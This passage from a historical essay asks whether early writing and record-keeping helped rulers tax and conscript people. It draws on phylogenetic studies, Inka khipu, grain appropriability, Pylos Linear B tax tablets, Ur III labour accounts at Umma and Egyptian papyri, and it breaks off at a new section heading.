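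The model also estimates that societies with writing became states at a rate of 0.17, about eight times the rate of 0.02 for those without it. States adopted writing at a rate of 0.15, about fifteen times the rate of 0.01 for other societies. Taken at face value, these results support the view that writing and the state each helped produce the other.

The result for taxes is more clearly in one direction. The estimated rate at which societies without taxes adopted writing was zero, and Opie and Atkinson conclude that societies most likely took up writing to record taxes they already raised. But five societies in the sample had writing and no taxes. If the rate really was zero, these societies or their ancestors must have raised taxes, then adopted writing, then given up taxes. It is at least as plausible that some of them learned to write from missionaries or traders.

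States in the model also never lost writing once they had it. The short-lived proto-Elamite script of Iran is a possible exception, though not a clear one, because Dahl thinks the tablets record the affairs of large households and not of states. After people stopped using it, seven or eight centuries passed before scribes in the region developed another script of their own. Dahl considers two explanations. The signs may have become too irregular to maintain, because scribes in Iran did not copy word lists as those at Uruk did. Or people may have decided that they did not want writing, as Parsa Daneshmand has argued. A sample made up mostly of societies from the last two centuries has little chance of including cases like this.

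*Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution*, a preprint responding to Opie and Atkinson, argues that the method cannot identify what caused states to form, and that their conclusions are therefore unwarranted. Opie and Atkinson had already conceded that their model limits any causal reading of the results and does not explicitly include borrowing between societies or the effects of the environment. They defended the method by citing earlier simulations in which it coped with realistic amounts of borrowing and did better than ordinary regression.

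They also repeated the analysis assuming that the earliest speakers in each of the ten largest language families had neither taxes nor writing, which seems likely. The score for taxes and writing fell from 19.9 to 9.15, which lowers the ratio from about 21,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1. This is still strong evidence of a connection.

The critic seems to be right about causes, at least for writing. A language tree is a reasonable guide to things people learn from their parents, but scripts have mostly spread between peoples who spoke different languages. If a kingdom and its script both came from a powerful neighbour, the model could make that one episode of imitation look like evidence that writing leads to states. The study is strong evidence that writing and states are related, but much weaker evidence about which came first.

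Something else may have driven both. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (*Science Advances*, 2022) used the Seshat database to test 17 possible causes of large, complex societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best-supported model, the main causes were more productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. If that is correct, many states may have grown through war and agriculture and taken up writing along the way. But iron weapons and cavalry mattered most in the first millennium BCE, more than two thousand years after the first tablets at Uruk, so the result is of limited help in explaining the earliest states.

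### An empire that kept its accounts on cords

States without writing are a more direct test of whether writing was necessary. The Inka, who governed millions along the Andes in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, kept their records on khipu, sets of knotted cords that hang from a thicker main cord. On many khipu the knots stand for decimal numbers, with units near the free end of each cord, tens above them and hundreds above those. A cord with three knots in the hundreds position, none in the tens and a knot of five turns in the units reads 305.

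In *Khipu Accounting in Ancient Peru* (2005), Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine showed how officials could combine such records. They used a computer to compare 21 khipu from Puruchuco, an Inka administrative centre near modern Lima, and found that seven of them fitted together on three levels. The numbers on a group of cords at one level add up to the number on a single cord at the level above.

If four cords on a khipu at the bottom level recorded 10, 12, 8 and 15 workers from four small groups, one cord on the khipu at the next level up would record 45. An official who saw only the second khipu would know how many workers there were but not which group had sent them. Anyone who doubted the total could add up the cords on the first khipu again. Some khipu on the same level also carry nearly identical numbers, perhaps because one keeper's cords served as a check on another's.

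Local keepers may have reported what they had collected so that their superiors could add it up, or the superiors may have set a total and divided it among the groups below. The cords would look the same in both cases, and nobody knows for certain what these numbers counted.

Either way, the khipu served much the same purpose as the larger clay accounts at Jemdet Nasr, without using written signs. Some researchers think that certain khipu also recorded names or stories, which would make them more like a script, but the sums at Puruchuco hold whether or not they are right.

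The Inka therefore show that an empire could do without script. But because they kept records with khipu, we can't learn from them whether a state needs records. To find out, we would need to know what happened to states that had neither writing nor anything like khipu.

### Kingdoms and cities without known records

One possible case is the Alur, a people of what are now Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whom the anthropologist Aidan Southall studied. People believed their king brought rain, and he also settled disputes. Separate communities accepted his authority as long as they found it useful. He had no one resembling a civil servant and could not force anyone to obey. Heldring counts this as a state because he defines a state as a stable political community that provides public goods, and peace between neighbours is a public good.

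Under Weber's definition, the Alur would not have had a state, so whether a state can exist without records depends partly on how we define a state. The Alur kingdom suggests that people can keep the peace over a wide area without much administration, but not that a ruler could tax or conscript them without it.

Much older and larger settlements in what is now Ukraine raise a similar problem. People of the Cucuteni-Trypillia culture built them in the fourth millennium BCE, around the time Uruk was growing. The houses stood in an orderly layout, and some settlements may have held many thousands of people, although archaeologists disagree about whether they lived there all year. Archaeologists have found no writing at any of them. Some settlements had no large buildings, others had buildings that seem to have been for common use, and there is no evidence of a wealthy or privileged class.

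Dahl uses these settlements to argue against Childe's view of writing as a mark of the city. If officials at Uruk began to write because they were short of resources, cities that never needed to write may have been more successful. The comparison is hard to judge because the Ukrainian settlements eventually disappeared, while Uruk was the first of a long line of Mesopotamian cities.

They do show that many people could live close together without written accounts, but they cannot show whether a ruler could have taxed or conscripted that many people without records, because there is no sign that anyone there tried.

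## How records changed what rulers could collect

Some goods are much easier than others for a ruler to assess, seize, store and move, a quality economists call appropriability. Barley in a granary, for example, is far more appropriable than a root still in the ground. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains where states arose. If they are right, some of the power that people credit to early records came from how easy the crops were to take.

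### Grain, cassava and surplus

The usual explanation of the first states, which goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, is that farming produced a surplus that could feed rulers, soldiers and officials. Childe's account of writing starts from the same surplus. Mayshar and colleagues object that some regions farmed productively for a very long time without developing states, and that people in many of these regions lived on roots and tubers.

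Cassava is the main example of a crop that is hard to tax. Farmers can dig it up at any time of year, so they don't need to store much of it. It rots soon after harvest, and because roots and tubers are about 70% water, it is heavy to carry for the food it provides. Grain ripens all at once, keeps well, and has to last until the next harvest, so a tax collector who comes at the right time will find most of a year's food in one place.

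They also argue that taxation can come before surplus. Suppose 100 farmers in a valley grow 100 loads of grain a year, which is exactly what they eat. A collector starts taking 10 loads a year, and farmers starve or leave until 80 remain. Each now has more land, so together they grow 90 loads. They eat 80, and the collector takes the surplus of 10, which exists only because of the tax.

Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors. In the paper's formal model, farmers are better off under a selfish ruler who keeps bandits away than with no ruler, because the ruler commits to a tax rate and bandits don't. However, the model assumes that the ruler keeps out all bandits and sticks to the promised rate.

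### Testing the theory

Mayshar and colleagues first used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that ranks more than 1,200 societies on a five-step scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Rulers may have made people grow grain, so comparing grain growers with everyone else would not show which caused which. The study therefore used estimates of how many more calories a hectare could yield under grain than under roots in the local climate. Rulers cannot change the climate, so the study could use these figures to estimate how grain affected rulers without mixing in the reverse effect.

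A study of 952 societies found that growing mainly grain raised a society's political hierarchy by about 1.2 levels, roughly the difference between a large chiefdom and a state. The estimate was 0.9 when the study compared societies only within the same continent. The productivity of the land had no clear effect of its own.

Most of these societies are from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so Mayshar, Moav and colleagues also looked at older evidence. In an earlier draft of the study (2019), they divided the land into squares one degree across and identified which contained a city by 400 CE. Of the squares where wild relatives of grain crops grew but those of root crops did not, 21% contained a city, compared with 1.3% of other squares. The gap was about half as large between squares in the same modern country, so part of it reflects other differences between regions.

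The study also examined what happened after 1500, when ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava across the Atlantic. Places where the new crops increased grain's advantage over roots tended to develop more hierarchy. European conquest happened at the same time and might explain this, but when the study left out colonies, the effect remained, though it was about a third smaller.

Direct evidence about taxes is much thinner. Grain growers seemed to bear heavier taxes, but only 56 societies had usable data, and the draft advises caution about this result. It also notes that grain could have led to hierarchy in other ways. For example, people may have needed leaders to manage shared stores or keep order among traders.

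### How well the theory holds up

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated the analysis of the Ethnographic Atlas in a paper also titled *The Origin of the State*. They got almost the same results with the original method, but weaker ones with several reasonable alternatives. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for grain's advantage over roots, the main estimate fell by half. An estimate that far from zero would turn up about one time in five even if grain had no effect. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew. In some versions of the analysis that accounted for climate, the productivity of the land mattered but grain did not.

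The replication did not test the evidence from ancient cities or from the period after 1500. Grain probably helped states form, but the claim that productive land made no difference is now hard to defend.

Archaeologists have raised other problems in reviews of Scott's *Against the Grain*, which makes a similar argument about grain. In *An Archaeobotanical Perspective on the Relationship between Grain Crops, Non-Grain Crops and States*, D'Alpoim Guedes (2019) points out that the Maya could store cassava underground for up to 16 weeks, and that people in the Andes freeze-dried potatoes. Burnt grain also survives better than mashed roots, so excavators may overestimate how much grain people ate. In the same reviews, Rod Campbell observes that many early rulers demanded labour instead of food. They could put people to work on the ruler's fields whatever those people grew at home.

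The Andean potatoes count against a simple division between grain and roots, but not against the idea of appropriability, because freeze-drying made them easier to store and therefore easier to take. Storage for sixteen weeks in an underground chamber is less of a problem for the theory, since a store of grain has to last a year. Campbell's objection is more serious, because a ruler who can command labour does not need a crop that is easy to seize.

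### What a written record adds

A collector can seize grain without writing anything down. But suppose that before the harvest a scribe inspects a village's fields and records that the village owes 30 sacks, less 2 because its smiths are exempt. The village delivers 25 and claims that the smiths' exemption is 5. The collector can look up the exemption, see that it is 2, and record a shortfall of 3. The next year, a different collector who has never visited the village can use the record to ask for the usual 28 sacks plus the missing 3.

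The record lets the collector claim more than the grain in sight that day. The village's debt remains after he leaves, so hiding grain until he goes does not clear it. The record could also help the village. If the next collector asks for 40 sacks, the village can appeal to the lower written figure, provided someone reads it out honestly.

### What the districts of Pylos owed

Tablets from the palace of Pylos in south-western Greece show several of these steps. Scribes wrote them around 1200 BCE in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek, and about 1,000 survive. One group, the Ma series, lists what 17 places in the kingdom's two provinces owed in six kinds of goods.

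Shelmerdine (1989) explains in *Mycenaean Taxation* that the six goods a place owed were nearly always in the ratio 7 : 7 : 2 : 3 : 1.5 : 150. Only two are securely identified, the first as a textile and the fourth as oxhides. A place that owed one "fiscal unit" therefore owed 7 textiles, 3 oxhides and fixed amounts of the other four goods, and a place that owed four units owed four times as much of each.

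The tablet for a place called Zamaewija records an assessment of about four units. It also records that one community was exempt from one unit of each good, a quarter of the total. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the ratio, with the exemption for good E rounded up to match the 2 on the tablet.

| Good | One fiscal unit | Four units | Assessment on the tablet | Exemption | Left to pay |
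|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (textile) | 7 | 28 | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| D (oxhides) | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 1.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 150 | 600 | 600 | 150 | 450 |

The figures for good E are inconsistent. The scribe assessed 5 where the ratio gives 6, then recorded a delivery of 6 when only 3 were still owed. Either the place delivered more than it owed or the scribe made a mistake. For the other goods, an official with this tablet could tell exactly how much to expect and how much of the gap was legitimate.

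The palace at Pylos recorded deliveries and debts as well as demands. Its tablet for Petono, the most heavily taxed place in the province, notes that the smiths "do not give" and has the abbreviation for a debt, although the amount is lost. The lower edge of a similar tablet from Knossos in Crete lists a deficit that includes six textiles. Another tablet at Pylos lists nine communities that owed flax. Nobody knows whether the Pylos palace recovered its debts, because the tablets come from shortly before it was destroyed, as *The Last Days of the Pylos Polity* (1995) discusses.

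### A tax without a census

The French scholar Michel Lejeune proposed in 1956 that the palace counted the people in each district and taxed them accordingly. W. F. Wyatt suggested in 1962 that officials instead decided how much they wanted from the whole kingdom and then divided that total among the districts.

The oxhide figures support Wyatt's argument. The places in the Further Province fall into four groups, each of which owed a total of 30 hides. One group is a single place that owed all 30, another is two places that owed 18 and 12, another is three places that owed 10 each, and the last is two places that owed 20 and 10. It would be a remarkable coincidence if population counts had produced such even totals.

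The other province owed 104 hides instead of 120, and its groups are less even, so officials seem to have granted reductions. Scholars disagree about how officials calculated them. Wyatt's theory assumes the kingdom had 80 fiscal units, while Shelmerdine suggests it could have had 100. Wyatt's version correctly predicts 27 of the 40 group totals and Shelmerdine's predicts 28, a difference too small to favor either.

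If Wyatt was right about the general method, the palace could tax a district while knowing very little about the people in it. Somebody local had to decide which households gave a hide, and the surviving assessments don't show how. The palace assessed flax in more detail, demanding it from individual villages. Shelmerdine thinks the amounts probably depended on how much each village could grow.

The palace also recorded only part of the economy. In the Ma series, the assessment for the whole kingdom was 520 textiles and 224 oxhides. *Mycenaean palatial economy* describes the taxed goods as mostly non-staples, such as spices, hides, flax and honey. Petrakis (2025) notes that excavators have found a far wider range of plants and animals than the palace records mention. According to Palaima (2004), most people dealt directly with clan chiefs and other local leaders and only occasionally with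 the palace. No one can put a percentage on what the tablets cover, but they leave out a large part of what people grew and ate.

Pylos fits poorly with a theory about grain, because its best-known tax schedule is for textiles, hides and other goods. Textiles and hides are easy to count, store and carry, so rulers could appropriate them too. But officials had to name them in advance, because a collector looking for food would not have returned with the right number of each.

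### Provinces and livestock under the kings of Ur

The Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled much of Mesopotamia from about 2100 to 2000 BCE, left far more records than Pylos. Under a system called *bala*, or "rotation", the provinces took turns making payments, month by month through the year. Tonia Sharlach's book *Provincial Taxation and the Ur III State* treats this as a tax. It compares tablets from Umma and Lagash, two provinces that paid, with those from Puzrish-Dagan, a livestock centre near the holy city of Nippur that received payments. Records from both sides are better evidence of collection than an assessment alone.

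But *Revisiting Bala*, a review of the book, disputes its account of the system, saying that the book misunderstands how accountants of the period worked. The review calls *bala* an economic, political and perhaps religious system, a broader description than "tax".

*Schlachtvieh aus Puzriš-Dagan* (Sallaberger 2004) summarises a common view that Puzrish-Dagan was the hub of a system that distributed farm produce, including animals, across the country, chiefly to supply the gods of Nippur. The scholar Bertrand Lafont, whom Sallaberger quotes, thought such a large and bureaucratic empire needed this system, and credited it to King Shulgi.

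The archive makes the state look as though it handled everything, which may be misleading. An animal normally appears in the accounts of Puzrish-Dagan because it passed through the centre. Sheep that a family kept, ate or sold to neighbours would not appear there. The tablets can therefore show that a very large number of animals moved through the state's yards, but not what share of the country's animals did. A record of sheep from a province also does not necessarily show who owned them before. They might have come from the governor's own flocks, from a temple, or from households that had little choice about giving them up.

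### Counting cattle, gold and fields in Egypt

The evidence from early Egypt is mostly about the counting itself. The Palermo Stone is a fragment of royal annals. Masons carved it centuries after the earliest events it records, but it probably preserves older records. The annals name each year after its main events. Under King Ninetjer, in the Second Dynasty (about 2890 to 2686 BCE), every second year is named partly after a numbered "count", from the fourth count to the tenth.

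The earliest entries to specify what officials counted name gold and fields, as Muhs (2016) points out in *The Early Dynastic Period*. Cattle appear later, although these counts are often called cattle counts. In the Old Kingdom (2686 to 2125 BCE) the cattle count was so regular that Egyptians used it to date years. Some entries are still hard to interpret, and *7th Count of Sneferu in the Palermo Stone* discusses one whose opening scholars have read in several ways.

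A count of fields was probably a survey of what the king could tax at harvest. It doesn't show whether people paid, and the annals give no totals that would show how much of the country officials reached. Some evidence of deliveries survives from the First Dynasty, when officials marked jars of oil and other goods as "received" or "delivered" from Upper or Lower Egypt. But these jars come from the tombs of kings and officials and represent only a tiny part of what people produced.

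Muhs thinks scribes probably did not register individual people or fields in this period, since they still wrote so little. Even in the Old Kingdom, he finds evidence only that whole estates and towns owed taxes. Their chiefs were personally responsible, and tomb scenes show men beating chiefs who had not paid. As at Pylos, the ruler could let someone local divide up the burden. Muhs suggests that the state adopted writing because it made collection efficient enough to cover the cost of scribes. That is reasonable, but no surviving figures show how much more the kings collected.

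Officials' own claims suggest that assessments were loose. Jursa and Moreno García (2015), in *The Ancient Near East and Egypt*, quote one who boasted of bringing in harvest taxes "tenfold over my assessment". Either the assessment was far too low, the official took far more than was due, or he made a false claim that he expected readers to admire. In each case, the written figure doesn't seem to have limited collection much. Jursa and Moreno García conclude that general assessments of wealth were probably approximate at best, which left room for corruption and for extra demands when the king needed money.

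### Tax, rent and redistribution

A tablet that records barley going into a storehouse may record a tax, or it may record a temple's own harvest, grown by the temple's workers on the temple's land. Many of the institutional accounts from Uruk could be records of such harvests.

Later Egyptian records show how hard it can be to tell taxes from rent. In the second millennium BCE, some cultivators worked standard plots of 20 arouras (about 5.5 hectares) that belonged to temples, the crown or high officials. They owed 10 sacks per aroura of "fresh" land, 7.5 for "tired" land and 5 for "high" land, so a full plot of fresh land required 200 sacks, or roughly 15,000 litres. The institution also provided the cultivator's yoke of oxen. This looks more like rent, or a farm manager's quota, than a property tax. People who held small plots of institutional land, probably as pay for service, owed 1.5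 sacks per aroura on only a small part of their land. An account that listed only the number of sacks would not show which arrangement it recorded.

Even the direction goods moved can be unclear from the numbers alone. On one tablet from Pylos, the palace hands out 25 pigs to nine places in much the same proportions as it taxed them. Petono, for example, gets 6 pigs, as many as its two neighbours combined. Without the accompanying words, a modern reader might well take this for another tax list.

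Other contributions supplied a large feast near Pylos, which the givers may have attended. Nakassis (2012) discusses a tablet that lists the food, which landholders owed according to how much land they held. Most scholars treat this obligation as a kind of tax, but if the landholders came to the feast, they got some of the food back.

Such systems can involve both redistribution and taxation, though scholars who call them redistribution often mean to contrast them with taxation. Redistribution describes where the goods ended up, and those goods were still taxes if the people who gave them could not refuse. A sheep that a province had to send to Puzrish-Dagan was a tax even if priests later shared the meat with the poor. To find out whether records gave rulers more power over the people they taxed, it is more useful to know what happened to those who didn't pay than where the goods went. The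 beating of chiefs in Egypt is some evidence of compulsion, and the lists of debts at Pylos at least show that the palace did not treat the goods as gifts.

The best evidence that records let rulers take more would be figures for the same fields before and after scribes began keeping accounts, but without accounts, none of these three states has earlier figures. The statistical link between taxes and writing shows only which societies had taxes, not how much they raised. The tablets from Pylos are good evidence that officials could demand particular goods from distant places and track who had not delivered. This probably let them collect more than they could have from memory, but nobody can say how much more.

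## How records were used to conscript and manage labour

Rulers could also demand labour, even where no crop was easy to seize. Corvée is labour that people must perform for a ruler or institution during part of the year. It differs from slavery, in which somebody owns the worker, and from paid work, which people can refuse. A list of workers may record any of these, and the earliest lists rarely show which kind.

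In these tablets, the first scribes listed some people much as they listed animals. Some scholars have concluded from this that the rulers of Uruk used writing to control large numbers of forced labourers, but the tablets are poor evidence for control on that scale.

### Workers in the format of a herd

Englund identifies about fifty proto-cuneiform accounts of labourers, many of whom he thinks were slaves. Scribes sorted these people by sex and age, much as they sorted animals. One account from Uruk lists five females and three males, then divides each group by age. The signs for male and female are the same as those used for young animals, and on the oldest tablets a single number sign marks both young cattle and young workers. The largest account totals at least 211 people.

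A tablet in the Schøyen Collection in Norway shows the format in more detail. *Babylonian Slaves* (Englund 2024) describes it as an account of 85 apparent slaves. The scribe listed them in two parts and put the total for each age group on the back. In the table below, the age labels are tentative readings, and the bottom figure for each part is the sum of its column.

| Age group | First part | Second part | Total on the back |
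|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 32 | 11 | 43 |
| Older children | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Three-year-olds | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Two-year-olds | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| One-year-olds | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone | 62 | 23 | 85 |

If the labels are right, 31 of the 85 were three years old or younger. They were too young to work, so the institution probably wanted to keep track of them until they could.

Next to each number, the scribe wrote what seem to be the names of the people in that group, including the small children. Herding accounts don't have these lists of names, so the comparison with livestock leaves out what may have been the most useful part of the record. If 31 adults turned up instead of 32, an official could use the names to find out who was missing, not just that somebody was.

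The number sign used for both children and young animals is also weaker evidence of ownership than it seems. It usually meant half of some unit, and Englund suggests that scribes used it for children because a child received about half an adult's ration, as in later periods. An office that hands out grain needs to count the adults and children it feeds, whether or not it owns them.

Scribes in Iran may have classed some workers with animals. They used a separate decimal system to count what seem to be domestic animals and low-status people, but counted foremen and high officials in the system that scribes at Uruk used for everyone. Englund speculates that this practice came from an older Mesopotamian habit of classing labourers with animals, though he says he cannot be certain the distinction meant anything at Uruk. The archaeologist Guillermo Algaze went further and argued that identifying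 people with domestic animals was a necessary stage in the formation of early states.

Some of the people on these tablets were probably slaves. Englund thinks that 27 workers listed at Jemdet Nasr were captives from raids on neighbouring peoples. He also describes an account at Uruk that lists eight people under a sign that later scribes used for exchanging goods at agreed values, which suggests that somebody had bartered for them. But both arguments rely on what the signs meant centuries later.

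### How many workers the first scribes listed

Kelley (2018), in *Gender, age, and labour organization in the earliest texts from Mesopotamia*, examined how the signs for man, woman and child are used in all the proto-cuneiform texts to find out how common such lists were. Fewer than 1% of the texts explicitly record people in the way Englund described. Kelley concludes that Algaze, Scott and others misapplied Englund's work by treating these signs as evidence that officials directly managed dependent or coerced workers on a large scale.

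Kelley and Englund roughly agree on the number of lists, since fifty accounts would be no more than 1% of a collection of over 5,000 texts. But counting signs can easily make the lists seem more common than they are. The sign for a woman appears in 434 texts, most of which are not lists of workers. The sign for a man appears in 172, but it could also be part of the name of a place or a product.

Kelley also found no lists of rations for workers identified by sex, although later Mesopotamian offices produced many. The closest early parallels are a few long proto-Elamite texts from Iran, which record rations for teams that include women and children. Scholars had read some Uruk tablets on the assumption that Uruk worked like the better-known states that came after it. Other recent studies suggest that some of the food records concern feasts and small distributions among the elite.

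Kelley points out that Uruk's expansion abroad was nearly over when the script appeared, so writing could at most have helped the city in its last few centuries of growth. This limits Algaze's earlier argument that writing helped southern Mesopotamia outgrow its neighbours by giving it an advantage in managing people.

A small share of tablets could still cover a large share of people, because one tablet can list many. But 211 people would be only about half a percent of a city of 40,000. Larger lists may have existed and been lost. Excavators at Uruk found only about a dozen of the fifty or so accounts. Nearly forty others are in the Schøyen Collection, which acquired them without a record of where they came from, so it is hard to say which institutions kept such lists, or how many did.

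The tablets from Uruk never mention the building of the city's monuments, which is the obvious place to look for conscripted labour. Dahl points out that the situation at Susa is nearly the reverse. Scribes there left longer lists of workers, but excavators have found no monumental buildings, probably because they have uncovered too little of the city. Perhaps the records of Uruk's builders have perished, or the building work took place before officials used the script. Neighbourhoods or temples may also have sent their own people to work by custom, so that nobody needed to write down their names. The tablets do not show which explanation is right, but they do not support the idea that officials used written lists to raise the workforce for Uruk's monuments.

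### A foreman's year at Umma

The evidence is far better for the Third Dynasty of Ur, about a thousand years later. More than 27,000 tablets survive from the province of Umma alone, and a great many are about managing labour.

In the winter of about 2041 BCE, a scribe at Umma listed the workers whom seven foremen had supplied for *bala*, the province's turn to contribute to the kingdom. Ur-gigir had sent 16 men and Lusag had sent 2. In total, the scribe recorded 72 men at work and 3 sick. Widell (2009), in *Two Ur III Texts from Umma*, interprets the tablet as a list that officials used to inspect and muster workers.

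A tablet in Illinois lists the same foremen and numbers, including the three sick men, but has no date and no mention of *bala*. Widell thinks it was a rough note that the scribe or a colleague later wrote up properly. Piotr Steinkeller, another specialist in the period, has argued that scribes usually wrote such records afterwards and somewhere else, relying on memory or on aids such as counting sticks. He admits there is no archaeological or written evidence for the sticks. If Widell is right, at least some of the figures come from a count that a scribe wrote down soon afterwards, while Steinkeller's view would mean that the office depended more on what people remembered or chose to report.

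Officials at Umma measured labour in worker-days, so ten men working for six days counted the same as sixty men working for one. A receipt in CDLI's *CDLB 2016/001, §2.3.6 (P392637)* credits a foreman called Šeškala with 60 worker-days (partly restored from broken text) at the threshing floor of a field. The seal on the tablet belongs to a scribe called Ur-Šulpa'e, so somebody other than the foreman had confirmed that the work took place.

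At the end of the year, the office balanced all such receipts against the work it had expected. Only a few of these annual accounts have been published, but one is Lusag's for the same year as the muster list. It credits him with 704 worker-days for *bala*. Two men working for a 30-day month would have supplied only 60, so the two on the muster list can have supplied only a small part of the total.

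According to Widell, officials first worked out how many days a foreman's workers should supply, based on the labour they had assigned to him. They then deducted the work his team had done and any other days for which he had a valid receipt. They carried the remainder into the next account as his deficit.

Suppose a foreman is in charge of 20 men who each owe 180 days. The office charges him with 3,600 worker-days plus 150 he still owes from last year, for a total of 3,750. He has receipts for 2,800 days on fields and canals and 600 for *bala*, and the office accepts another 100 days of sickness. That comes to 3,500, so he starts the next year owing 250 days. His debt has grown by 100 days even though he accounted for nearly all the days his men owed this year.

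Englund also studied these later accounts and found that deficits were common. A foreman could carry one until he died, when officials might seize his property and put members of his household to work. This gave foremen a strong reason to chase absent workers. It is less clear that they were liable for everyone who ran away, since nobody has found a text in which officials punish a foreman for losing a large part of his team. Pottorf (2025), in *UN-il2 (“Menials”) as a Serflike Social Stratum during the Ur III Period*, discusses one possible case of personal liability, in which a citizen named Lu-Šara may have had to do a low-status worker's job because that worker had escaped from his custody. Pottorf is not sure of this reading, or of how long the punishment would have lasted.

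### Who owed labour, and for how long

Pottorf divides the people of Umma and the surrounding region into three main groups. Citizens were free, and most of the men owed labour for part of the year. Slaves worked full time, and their owners could sell them. Menials, Pottorf's term for the group in between, were legally free but also had to work full time. They probably lived with their families, as citizens did, but most were poor.

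The table below converts Pottorf's figures for days off into days of service, using the administrative year of 360 days.

| Workers | Days off | Days of service in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen men, most work | 15 a month | 180 |
| Citizen men, cultivating fields | 15 a month for 3 to 4 months | 300 to 315 |
| Menial men, most work | 3 a month | 324 |
| Menial men, cultivating fields | 3 a month for 3 to 4 months | 348 to 351 |
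| Menial women | usually 5 to 6 a month | 288 to 300 |

A citizen whom officials assigned to cultivation worked nearly as many days as a menial, although historians often describe the citizens' service as half-time. Officials could give him different work the following year, so he did not necessarily work that many days each time he served. The accounts do not separate festivals from workdays, so some of the days counted as work may have been festivals.

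Both citizens and menials received something for their service. Most citizen men had the use of a plot of land that supported their families. So did about half of the menial men, though their plots tended to be smaller and yield less. The other menials and all slaves got a monthly allowance of barley. A man could also get temporary leave from service to support elderly parents, though slaves probably could not.

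Hired workers were mostly citizens, who could take on the work in their free time. Their wages were higher than the allowances for compulsory service, and by one estimate were six or seven times the lowest barley ration. Institutions apparently paid this much even though they could conscript people, presumably because conscripts were not always available when needed. The high wages suggest that compulsory labour saved the institutions a good deal of money.

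These arrangements were not always separate. In one pair of texts, a slave named Urmes appears to have served 200 days in his owner's place, so slaves may have done some of the corvée that free men owed. Citizen women did not usually owe service, but if their male relatives failed to serve, officials could put the women to work as a penalty.

*Slavery and Freedom in the Third Dynasty of Ur* (2010) goes further. It questions the idea of a scale from slavery to freedom and calls slavery an inexact and even rhetorical label. Pottorf defines slaves more narrowly, as people somebody legally owned. If all compulsory work counts as slavery, it was everywhere in this kingdom, but under Pottorf's definition slaves were probably the smallest of the three groups. The narrower definition is more useful for judging how officials used records, since an official had to know how many days a citizen owed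 but could put a slave to work every day.

### A work log and a list of fugitives in Egypt

The oldest inscribed papyri yet found in Egypt include a work log from the reign of Khufu, the king who built the Great Pyramid around 2600 to 2550 BCE. A team under the French archaeologist Pierre Tallet discovered them in 2013 at Wadi al-Jarf, an abandoned harbour on the Red Sea. The log belonged to Merer, an inspector in charge of about 40 men. For several months, they shipped limestone from the quarries at Tura across the Nile to the pyramid site at Giza.

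Merer's log records where the crew worked each day and where it spent the night. The men loaded stone, sailed to Giza and returned for more, making two or three round trips in about ten days. Other papyri from the site are accounts of food and other supplies. Tallet sees the crew as skilled and well-provisioned workers, which does not fit the popular picture of slaves building the pyramids. But the men could have been well fed and still had no choice about being there, and the log does not record how they joined the crew.

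The log also differs from the accounts at Umma in that it records what the crew did but does not compare this with a number of days owed. Its main use was probably to coordinate boats, stone and food across a long distance. The log is better evidence that writing increased the state's capacity than that it took power from workers.

Merer's papyri also show why we should be careful about concluding from the Uruk tablets that officials there kept no records of builders. The papyri survived because the crew left them at a remote desert harbour, and without them we would have no daily record of anyone moving stone for the Great Pyramid. Clay lasts much better than papyrus, so the lack of builders in thousands of Uruk tablets is stronger evidence than a similar gap in Egypt would be, but a single lucky find could still change the conclusion.

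In 1955, the Egyptologist William Hayes published a papyrus that is now in the Brooklyn Museum. One side has a list, from around 1800 BCE, of about 80 people from southern Egypt who had fled compulsory labour for the state. The entries identify each fugitive and record what officials had done about the case, usually ending with a note that the case was complete. They mention an institution usually translated as the Great Prison, and refer to specific laws about people who ran away from their service.

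Many entries record an order to release the fugitive's "people" from a court. Scholars generally take this to mean that officials had held family members until the fugitive came back or the case was settled. If so, running away did not end the obligation, because the state could identify the relatives left behind and detain them. The list doesn't show how many others escaped and were never caught.

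On the back of the same papyrus, a later scribe listed about 95 household servants, many with foreign names, as part of a woman's legal claim to own them. Unlike the fugitives listed on the front, who owed work to the state, these servants belonged to a private household.

### What lists added to force and custom

People could organise a great deal of labour without writing. Inka officials did it with knotted cords, and a village chief who knew every household could do it from memory. Where neighbours expected each family to send someone to repair the canal, they would soon complain to a family that sent nobody.

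Labour is harder to manage from a distance. A governor who asks a village for 50 men may not know whether it sent its strongest workers or the same few as last year. A list of names lets him check who came, and a count of days also lets him claim arrears, as a tax collector could with a record of unpaid grain. At Umma, officials turned a general duty to serve into a measured debt and made a foreman answerable for it.

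As with grain, the written figure could also protect the people who owed it. If a citizen owed 180 days and the record showed he had served them all, he had grounds to refuse the next demand. Leave for men with elderly parents would also have been easier to defend if it had been recorded. However, the foreman and the scribes kept these records, and few labourers could have read them. It is unclear how often a worker used one successfully against the people in charge.

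Officials still needed force. Menials often fled from Umma, and officials sent people after them and locked up some of those they caught. The pursuers could use a list to learn whom to look for, but they still had to catch them. We also can't easily separate the effect of the lists from that of the prisons and guards, because the kings of Ur used all of them at once. We have no figures for how much labour the province supplied before its officials kept such detailed accounts.

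The lists also helped institutions feed their workers. A text in the online collection i3-mesop-oil records an inspection of barley and wool allowances for women whom various individuals had dedicated to shrines around Umma. The women included weavers, millers and sesame-oil pressers. A woman who depended on those allowances might have gone hungry if she stayed off the list, so she had a reason to be counted even if she had never agreed to the work.

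## How rulers checked their officials, and what power officials kept

Rulers who used records to control farmers and labourers also had to control the people who kept the records, because those people could profit from them. If a weaver died and an official left her name on a ration list like the one at Umma, her barley would keep coming, and he could take it without anyone in the capital easily finding out.

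### A storehouse and its keeper

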